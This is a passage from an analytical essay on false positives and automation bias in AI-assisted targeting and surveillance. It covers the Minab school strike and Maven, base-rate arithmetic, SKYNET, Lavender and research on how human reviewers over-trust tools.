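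At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, also by Bloomberg, reports that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years but never updated the database.

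That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. It contains the national target lists and the no-strike lists, which are supposed to protect places such as schools. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "long-standing deficiencies" in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for MIDB and its more automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Both are in use, but the move to MARS is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under a Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026.

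Keeping such records current by hand takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it. The Los Angeles Times reports that when relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the critical targets there took more than a year. Before the attack on Iran, analysts had far less time and thousands of records to update.

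### Warnings that commanders set aside

The old databases had a safeguard against outdated intelligence. CNN reported in July that records of Iranian targets carried warnings that the intelligence was years out of date. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which retells the CNN report, says both MIDB and MARS indicated the information needed updating before use. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the same report, says a senior officer had to approve a target with such a warning before it could go on the strike list.

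Senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had first updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets. Fixed sites such as the one in Minab came later, and the bombing began before analysts had reached them all.

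That order of work is easier to defend than the approval. Missile launchers move and can shoot back, so their records go out of date faster and mistakes about them endanger American crews. But a building's use can also change. If most fixed sites carried the same warning, commanders could not easily use it to tell the dangerous records from the merely old ones. They would have had to waive nearly all the warnings or drop much of the target list.

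### What Maven added

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, sat between the old databases and the commanders. It combines more than 150 sources of data and lets officers plan and coordinate operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that commanders previously had to consult "eight or nine systems". With Maven, they can identify a target, choose the means of attack and order the attack from the same screen.

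Maven listed the site in Minab under its old classification as an IRGC facility and recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The reports don't establish that a language model chose the school. A simple database query for IRGC naval sites would also have returned the school, because it was listed as one.

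Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. It is compatible with CNN's account of the warnings, because staff working in Maven may not have seen what the databases contained, or may have assumed that any serious problem would already have stopped the target from reaching them.

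Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may be right about the contract, but if the users thought Maven checked the age of the data and Palantir thought the users did, nobody was checking it.

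Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising a Semafor report from March, reports former military officials' view that people, not AI, caused the disaster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the original Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both points are fair, but officials involved in the inquiry list overreliance on AI among the causes. That is also a human error, and people had less opportunity to make it under the old system.

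Other reviewers could have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that they helped compile no-strike lists and confirm that targets were military sites. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the error. Military doctrine also allows commanders to order target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind each target. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this for the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder notes that it is still unclear whether Centcom did it.

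### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and grouped relatives together. Its count, last updated on 8 October, is at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, which doesn't disprove the higher Iranian figure. But it provides an independent count, which was missing in March, when the journalist Banafsheh Zand complained in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that only regime sources had confirmed the number of dead.

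In March, Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". The investigating general, from outside Centcom, submitted findings in April, and Centcom has held them since. Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had also not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced that stage. CNN's other sources said that both could have happened at the same time, and that Centcom had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews while commanders who might have learned from them were still ordering strikes.

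In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon maintains that its investigation is still under way, so the 30 days might not begin for some time.

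Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the defence bill was still unresolved in mid-November, after the elections, and that Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, have promised close oversight of the Pentagon. Head Topics' *Hegseth holds first Pentagon briefing since May as House impeachment vote nears* (2026) reports that articles of impeachment against Hegseth accuse him of failing to protect civilians, among other charges. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that there was still no official explanation of the strike.

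### Should the Pentagon have replaced the old system sooner?

The case for replacing the old record systems is strong. The error was in MIDB years before Maven became central to American operations, and officers consulting eight or nine separate systems could have bombed the same building. Older methods have killed the wrong people, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A tool that connected the analyst's note to the target record would have shown the right information to someone who could use it.

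Software could also have checked for the school without secret intelligence. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public websites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. Even a poor check could be worthwhile, because an analyst could resolve a false alarm in a few minutes with a recent photograph. An army that knew about the check could label a barracks as a school, but the map would still be useful if a person looked at the flagged locations.

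A new database keeps the old errors if it takes in the old records. MARS, the intended replacement for MIDB, reportedly carried the same warnings about stale data. Somebody still has to re-examine each site or build a tool that can do so reliably. If CNN's sources are right, the system had detected that the intelligence was old and senior officers went ahead despite the warning, so more accurate detection alone might not have changed their decision.

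Speed makes this worse when the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose a team has 100 hours to check targets. With 100 targets, it can spend an hour on each, but with 1,000 it has only six minutes. Even if the same share of records is bad, there are ten times as many bad ones to catch, and the team will probably catch a smaller proportion of them.

In the invented example from earlier, a new tool could flag exactly the same 300 documents as the old filter but present them so well that reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 99% to 90%. Expected loss would then rise from 1,760 to 4,100, even though the tool is as accurate as the old filter. Something like this may have happened at Centcom, where the expectation that Maven would flag bad data could have weakened the human check. That expectation may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output without looking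 for other evidence.

The error at Minab can't show whether targeting with Maven is more or less accurate overall. Judging that would require the number of wrong targets among all those struck, a comparable number for older campaigns planned without Maven, and an estimate of the harm done by real threats that a slower process would have left alone. The Pentagon has published none of these. A process that is better than its predecessor could still make one terrible error in thousands of strikes, but the cuts to the civilian-harm teams make it harder to assume that this process is better.

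The order of the changes is easier to criticise. The Pentagon sped up target selection before it had repaired the records the targets came from, and it cut a group of reviewers at about the same time. Repairing the records first would have reduced the number of false positives entering the process, whatever software came afterwards. In either case, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out, the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Automation arguably makes that duty more demanding, because easier checks make more verification feasible.

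Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the number of anomalies caught doesn't measure what share of errors the function finds (its recall) or what share of its flags are correct (its precision). To judge the function, Centcom would need to run it on records that analysts have recently checked by hand, including some they know to be out of date, and count how many of the outdated records it misses.

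## What do false positives cost?

The harm from a false positive depends on what people do with the flag, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. The number of false positives depends on both the tool and how rare its target is, and the effect of rarity is easy to underestimate.

### A hundred targets among a million people

A tool's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, which is different from the share of its flags that are wrong. In the earlier table of 1,000 documents, the tool wrongly flagged 34 of the 980 irrelevant ones, a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, but those 34 made up 68% of its flags.

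Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Of all the cases examined, a share *r* × *b* are real and flagged, and a share *f* × (1 − *b*) are harmless and flagged. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is therefore *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

*Precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))*

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are planning attacks, with a tool that has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

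| | Planning an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 people the tool flags, 99 are terrorists, so its precision is just under 1%. Its accuracy is 99%, and an official who hears only that figure could easily conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be a terrorist.

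Raising recall to 100%, so that the tool found all 100 plotters, would increase precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. The tool could wrongly flag only 99 of the 999,900 harmless people, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, if half its flags were to be correct. A precision of 90% would require a rate of about 1 in 90,000. The agency also probably doesn't know the base rate. If there were 10 plotters instead of 100, the tool would flag almost as many people, but only about one in a thousand flags would be correct.

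The tool is still useful for triage, which means deciding whom to look at first. One person in 10,000 in the whole population is a plotter, compared with 1 in 102 of those flagged, so plotters are about 98 times as common among the flagged. A team with time to look into 1,000 people would expect to find about ten plotters among the flagged, but would probably find none in a random selection from the whole million. The tool's flags are useless as grounds for arrest, however, because 101 of every 102 people arrested would be innocent.

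### When is a flag worth acting on?

Suppose a flagged person has a probability *p* of being a real target. If the agency acts, it does harm when the person is innocent, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × the harm of a false positive. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × the harm of a false negative. Setting the expected harm of acting below that of doing nothing and solving for *p* gives the threshold above which acting does less expected harm.

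*Flag or act when p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)*

At a warning desk, acting on a flag may mean that an analyst spends an hour reading a file. If that hour counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed plotter as a loss of 1,000, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Each person flagged in the example has an almost 1% chance of being a plotter, so every file is worth an hour's reading.

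A strike list needs a much higher threshold. A commander who thinks that killing an innocent person is 20 times as bad as leaving a fighter alone should require a probability above 20/21, or about 95%. Even a commander who considers the two equally bad should require more than 50%. To justify striking everybody the tool flagged, he would have to believe that leaving one plotter alone was more than 101 times as bad as killing one innocent person. Other steps between the file and the strike, such as tapping a phone or questioning somebody, each have their own threshold.

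The rule works only with a calibrated probability. Many tools produce a score from 1 to 100 instead, and a score of 95 may correspond to a probability of 95% or of 5%. A score that was well calibrated in one city can be badly wrong in another where the base rate is lower.

The rule also assumes that a correct decision does no harm, which is rarely true of an air strike. If a strike will harm bystanders whether or not the target is real, that harm should count against striking.

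*Strike when p > (cost of a false positive + harm to bystanders) / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)*

Once the harm to bystanders equals the harm from leaving the target alone, the strike isn't justified even if the target's identity is certain.

### Who pays

False positives take up analysts' time. At an hour each, checking the 10,098 flags in the example would occupy between five and six analysts for a full year. If the office has fewer people, checking flags takes time from other work, such as following up tips from informants. Suppose a tip also takes an hour to check and one in ten is real. Analysts would then find a plotter in about one of every 102 flags, compared with one of every ten tips. An office that checks both in order of arrival will find fewer plotters than it did before it bought the tool. It can avoid this by checking the tips first, but only if it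 knows how much less reliable the flags are. Frequent false alarms also make people slower to believe later ones.

False positives also harm the people wrongly flagged, and these harms don't appear in the budget of the office that runs the tool. Harper (2007), a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned a Senate committee that predictive searches for terrorists would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation because of lawful behaviour. Most people under surveillance never find out, so they can't correct the mistake. Others may lose their liberty or, if they are put on a strike list, their lives.

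A missed attack can do more harm than all of this. Nearly 3,000 people died on 11 September 2001. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, recount that two of the hijackers were already suspects. In late August the FBI assigned the search for one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The FBI classed the lead as routine and gave him 30 days to open a case. It had a true positive and gave it too little attention. Large numbers of false leads cause the same problem, because they leave investigators less time for the real ones.

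Officials who remember such an attack may want to set the cost of a miss extremely high. Raising it from 1,000 units to 1,000,000 would lower the threshold for investigation to about one in a million. The 989,902 people the tool did not flag include one plotter, so they would just cross that threshold, and the rule would recommend investigating the whole population. That would take about 550 analysts a year. The calculation fails because it values every analyst hour equally, however few are left, and counts the intrusion on a million innocent people as nothing. A very high cost for missed attacks is therefore not enough to justify a very low threshold, and the agency also has to show that it can investigate the people it flags.

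### The data-mining debate

Jonas and Harper wrote their paper when American agencies were considering whether to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Jeff Jonas was then chief scientist of a data-analysis group at IBM. Congress had stopped funding the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme in 2003 because of privacy concerns, but in 2004 the Government Accountability Office counted 14 planned or active data-mining programmes for analysing intelligence and detecting terrorist activity.

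The two writers objected to "predictive data mining", in which software searches a whole population for people who fit a pattern. They did not object to following links from a known suspect to his flatmates, phone numbers and bank cards, and thought that doing so could have exposed much of the September 11 plot.

They argue that there are too few major terrorist attacks to train software to predict them. A retailer can learn from millions of purchases and a bank from thousands of frauds a year, but major attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ from one another. Software can therefore only look for unusual behaviour, which terrorists can avoid by acting normally.

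Jonas and Harper also made the base-rate argument with a medical example. A test detects 99% of cases of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. If all 300 million Americans took the test, it would find 297,000 patients and send nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. Elsewhere, Jonas and Harper use the term "false positive" less carefully, writing that false positives in direct marketing typically exceed 90%, meaning that over 90% of the people contacted don't buy anything. That figure is the share of flags that are wrong, so it can't be compared with the medical test's 1%, which is the share of healthy people who are wrongly flagged.

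Jonas and Harper's best evidence from practice is a search by Hank Asher, owner of the information company Seisint. Just after the September 11 attacks, he searched American records for people who fitted a profile he had created, in which ethnicity and religion were key elements. He found 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attack and how.

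As a way to narrow the search, though, the list was remarkable. Five of its 1,200 names were hijackers, a rate roughly 65,000 times that of 19 hijackers among 300 million people. But Asher had fitted his profile to an attack that had already happened, so nobody can tell whether a similar search in August 2001 would have found anyone.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the most detailed reply in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale argued that an agency should judge a search by its lift, which is how much more common real cases are in the selected group than in the whole population. If a shop gets a 5% response from a selected group, when the general public would have given 2.5%, it has halved its marketing cost per response, even though 95% of its letters still go unanswered.

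Taipale argued that preparations for attacks are common enough to provide training data, even though attacks are rare. Software can learn to detect identity theft, suspicious money transfers or weapons purchases, and an agency can combine the results. Terrorists who change their behaviour to avoid detection may also give themselves away, as drivers did when they avoided British roadblocks by turning onto side roads that soldiers were watching.

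He accepted the base-rate arithmetic for a single search but said that real systems work in stages, each applied only to the people flagged in the one before. Suppose, in the example of a million people above, that a second test with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is applied to the 10,098 people flagged. It would flag 89 plotters and about 100 innocent people, raising precision from 1% to 47%. A third test with the same rates would leave 80 plotters and one innocent person.

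These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If the first test flags a lorry driver because he crosses the border often, a second test that also relies on travel records will probably flag him too. If the second test flagged half of the innocent people it checked instead of 1%, precision would stay below 2%. Taipale cited early research in which staged systems greatly reduced false positives and missed almost nobody, but he acknowledged that they still needed testing in real detection work.

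The constitutional part of the dispute also concerned how much a match with a pattern reveals. Jonas and Harper argued that a pattern could justify investigating someone only if it fitted terrorist planning and did not fit ordinary lawful behaviour. Taipale answered that the Supreme Court had, in at least six cases, upheld the use of drug courier profiles to stop people. In his view, courts should consider how strongly a pattern points to wrongdoing, regardless of whether a computer found it.

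The two sides were closer than their language suggests. Taipale wanted agencies to use the results only to decide whom to investigate, never as proof or as an automatic trigger for serious consequences. He quoted a blog post in which Jonas called data mining "quite useful for triaging" when the government has more suspects than it can pursue, such as hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas. Taipale's clearest example, a traveller who shares a frequent-flyer number with a suspected terrorist, starts from a known suspect, the kind of search Jonas and Harper recommended.

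Taipale was right that low precision alone doesn't make a search worthless. But Jonas and Harper had the stronger argument about searches of whole populations, because the people proposing them had not shown that the later stages could rule out enough innocent people without an unacceptable burden. Neither side could cite results from a working programme. When the committee asked Harper whether data mining had prevented any attacks, he replied that secrecy made it difficult to establish which programmes used it, let alone whether it worked.

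### What the SKYNET slides show

One such programme later became public when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked *SKYNET*, an NSA presentation from June 2012. The agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers from how they used their mobile phones.

The NSA knew of seven phones that belonged to couriers and had records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. To test its software, it hid one of the seven, trained the software to distinguish the other six from randomly chosen phones, and checked whether the software could find the hidden one. It repeated this for each courier phone. When the software was set to miss half the couriers, its false-positive rate was 0.18%. The NSA then added phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate dropped to 0.008%.

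Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones. The improved version's rate of 0.008% would still wrongly flag 4,400. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the improved version would find 50 of them and have a precision of about 1%. If 1,000 did, its precision would be about 10%. The slides don't estimate the number of couriers, so the precision can't be calculated from them.

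The software looks better as a triage tool. Of the 100 phones it ranked highest, 6 were already NSA surveillance targets, 46 times as many as a random choice would have produced. The other 94 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers, innocent people or a mix of the two, and the slides don't show which.

The error rates are uncertain. With seven known couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by 14 percentage points. The NSA also appears to have measured the false-positive rates on a sample of 100,000 phones, in which 0.008% is eight phones. It assumed that none of the phones in that random sample belonged to couriers, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare. A larger problem is that seven phones and some keyword matches may not represent couriers in general. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the method "ridiculously optimistic" because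 of a flaw in how the NSA trained it, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. The text of the slides describes an experiment with "preliminary" results and mentions no strikes. Popular Science noted that nobody outside the NSA knew whether the agency had refined, abandoned or used the software.

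The leaked material includes one named person who appears to be a false positive. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the system had flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas for his work. A reporter who interviews militants and a courier who carries their messages may visit the same towns, and even much more travel data might not distinguish them.

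### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used similar software to choose people to bomb in Gaza. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the software, Lavender, rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

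About two weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% to be correct. The army then approved the lists for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man.

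The remaining 10% is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which implies a precision of 90%. It is not the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-militants who were flagged. If the 10% held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so Lavender's false-positive rate would have been about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% that the NSA first measured for SKYNET. SKYNET's precision at that rate was probably far below 1%. The difference in precision comes mainly from the base rate, because there were tens of thousands of militants in Gaza and probably very few couriers in Pakistan.

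By the threshold rule, 90% is too low for a commander who considers a wrongful killing more than nine times as bad as leaving a junior fighter alone. The 90% figure also leaves out harm to bystanders. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and it often bombed the targets at home with their families. Harm on that scale could rule out a strike even if the identification were certain.

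The 10% may also be too low. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People just above a lowered threshold are less likely to be militants than the average person on the list. If a strict threshold marks 30,000 people with 93% precision and a looser one marks 37,000 with 90%, only 77% of the 7,000 people added would be militants. The decision to lower the threshold should depend on that 77%, and a shortage of targets doesn't make a wrongful killing less serious.

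The loose definition of a militant was another problem. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of a Hamas-run ministry. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. Other errors came from shared names, relatives with similar habits and phones that had changed hands.

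One officer defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort judgement. But comparing the two methods would require an error rate for targets chosen by people, and Abraham's sources gave none. The army had also stopped doing the slow individual checks it previously required before bombing someone at home.

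The Israeli military (IDF) denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it doesn't use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

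The directives may exist and officers may have ignored them, so that part of the denial doesn't contradict what the sources said they did. The accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold set by the army. The commander also stressed that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

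Further research on Lavender has not produced a better estimate of its error rate. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes Lavender as learning from known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. An army that trains software this way has no list of confirmed civilians to test it on. It can estimate precision, the share of flagged people who are militants, by investigating a sample of them, as the Israeli officers reportedly did, but that sample can't show how many militants the software missed.

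### Face recognition in London

Some searches for rare targets achieve high precision. In its 2025 annual report on live face recognition, London's Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces scanned in a year. That false-positive rate, about 1 in 300,000, is some 30 times lower than the rate that would give even odds in the example of a million people. The police made 962 arrests with the system's help. If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99% or more of the alerts were correct.

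The cameras have an easier task than SKYNET had. They compare each face with photographs of people on a watch list, whereas SKYNET looked for strangers who behaved like couriers. This is close to the distinction Jonas and Harper drew between following known suspects and searching for a pattern. An officer can also stop the person and check their identity within minutes, so the police discover most false positives quickly and with modest harm.

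Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black, although ten cases are too few to measure the size of any difference. The count of false alerts leaves out wanted people who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

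## Why do analysts trust a tool too much or too little?

Analysts can rarely find out within minutes whether a tool was right, unlike the London police officers who check face-recognition alerts on the street. They have to decide how closely to examine each item a tool gives them, and that decision depends largely on how much they trust the tool.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output despite other evidence, or without looking for any. For example, an analyst might accept "missile parts" in a machine-written summary even though the transcript beside it has only "parts". Complacency is monitoring a tool less closely because it usually works. After a few good weeks, the analyst might stop opening the transcripts. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than whatever they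 use instead.

Automation bias and complacency overlap, but different kinds of tool failure reveal them. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. An analyst shows automation bias by accepting a tool's link between a message and the wrong Yusuf, and complacency by failing to notice that the tool left the message out.

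### Trust in the case at hand

Analysts' trust in a tool is well placed when they trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. Accepting answers at a rate that matches the tool's overall accuracy is not enough. If a tool is right 90% of the time and an analyst rejects one answer in ten at random, most of the rejected answers will be correct.

For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, the accuracy of the analyst and tool together is easy to calculate.

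*Joint accuracy = tool's accuracy × share of right answers accepted + tool's error rate × share of wrong answers rejected*

The figures below are for four invented analysts who use the same tool, which is right 90% of the time.

| Analyst | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 10% | 82% |
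| Has some ability to spot errors | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Spots errors well | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |

The third analyst is eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but she is still slightly less accurate than the tool alone. The tool gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so her corrections would do more good than harm only if she were more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. An analyst whose corrections improved the results of one tool can therefore worsen the results of a more accurate one, even if her judgement is as good as before.

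The formula counts all errors equally, so it can undervalue an analyst who discards five sound leads but prevents one raid on the wrong house.

### What happens when people monitor automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in two experiments, each flying a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

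After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four in five for people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed nearly all the failures and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

Competition for attention therefore seems to be an important part of the explanation. Analysts can seldom monitor a tool and do nothing else, so their situation is closer to that of the volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel.

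A steady error rate helps a manager plan the work, but it may make the person who has to catch the errors less watchful. Consistency helped the office that sent handwritten pages to a clerk because the office knew which pages its tool would get wrong. The volunteers had only a general impression of how often the routine failed and couldn't tell when it would fail next.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished omission errors, in which people fail to respond to a problem because an automated aid didn't alert them, from commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong instruction. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the experiment, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The researchers told the aided volunteers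 that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

When the aid failed to mention an event, volunteers using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for volunteers who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, volunteers followed it in about 65% of cases. Some of them may not have looked at the instruments, while others may have looked and believed the aid anyway, and these two groups would need different help.

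These comparisons cover only the events on which the aid failed. They don't show that people are better off without one, because an aid that helps with most events can still improve results overall. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Automation helps while it works, but a higher degree of automation does more harm when it fails.

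*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which Parasuraman co-wrote, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Mosier and colleagues even found that more experienced airline pilots made more omission errors.

The pattern among doctors is different. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from about 82% to 46%. The radiologists saw each suggestion before recording their own view, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had judged first.

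People can also abandon a correct opinion they have already formed. Friedman and colleagues (1999) asked clinicians to diagnose cases before and after consulting a computer program. In 6% of cases, the clinicians gave up their correct decision and followed the program's wrong advice, although the program improved more decisions than it worsened.

The user isn't necessarily to blame for all this. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead managers about why people miss errors, and that managers then favour training or new procedures that address only some of the causes. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names may have trusted the software too much. He may also have been doing what his superiors expected, in which case a course on automation bias would have changed little.

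### Why are rare errors hard to see?

A reviewer who checks a good tool's output is looking for rare errors. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for hand tools in overlapping, half-transparent photographs, a little like an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

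People also decided much faster that a picture was empty when targets were rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two likely causes: people stop searching earlier, and they demand more evidence before reporting a target. The second also reduces false alarms, so rarity doesn't make people worse at every part of the task.

Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined even rarer targets, using millions of searches from a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and missing an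 item in a game endangers no passengers.

Professionals also miss targets more often when those targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and notes that researchers have had trouble reducing it. But the size of the effect depends on the task. In one laboratory study, people who could correct their last response caught many of their misses, because they had answered too fast and soon realised it. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

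If reviewing text works like searching pictures, people will catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as those errors become rarer. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found direct support for this in a flight simulation, where people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable.

The paradox is easy to overstate, because a lower catch rate doesn't always let more errors through.

*Share of outputs that are wrong and pass review = tool's error rate × reviewers' miss rate*

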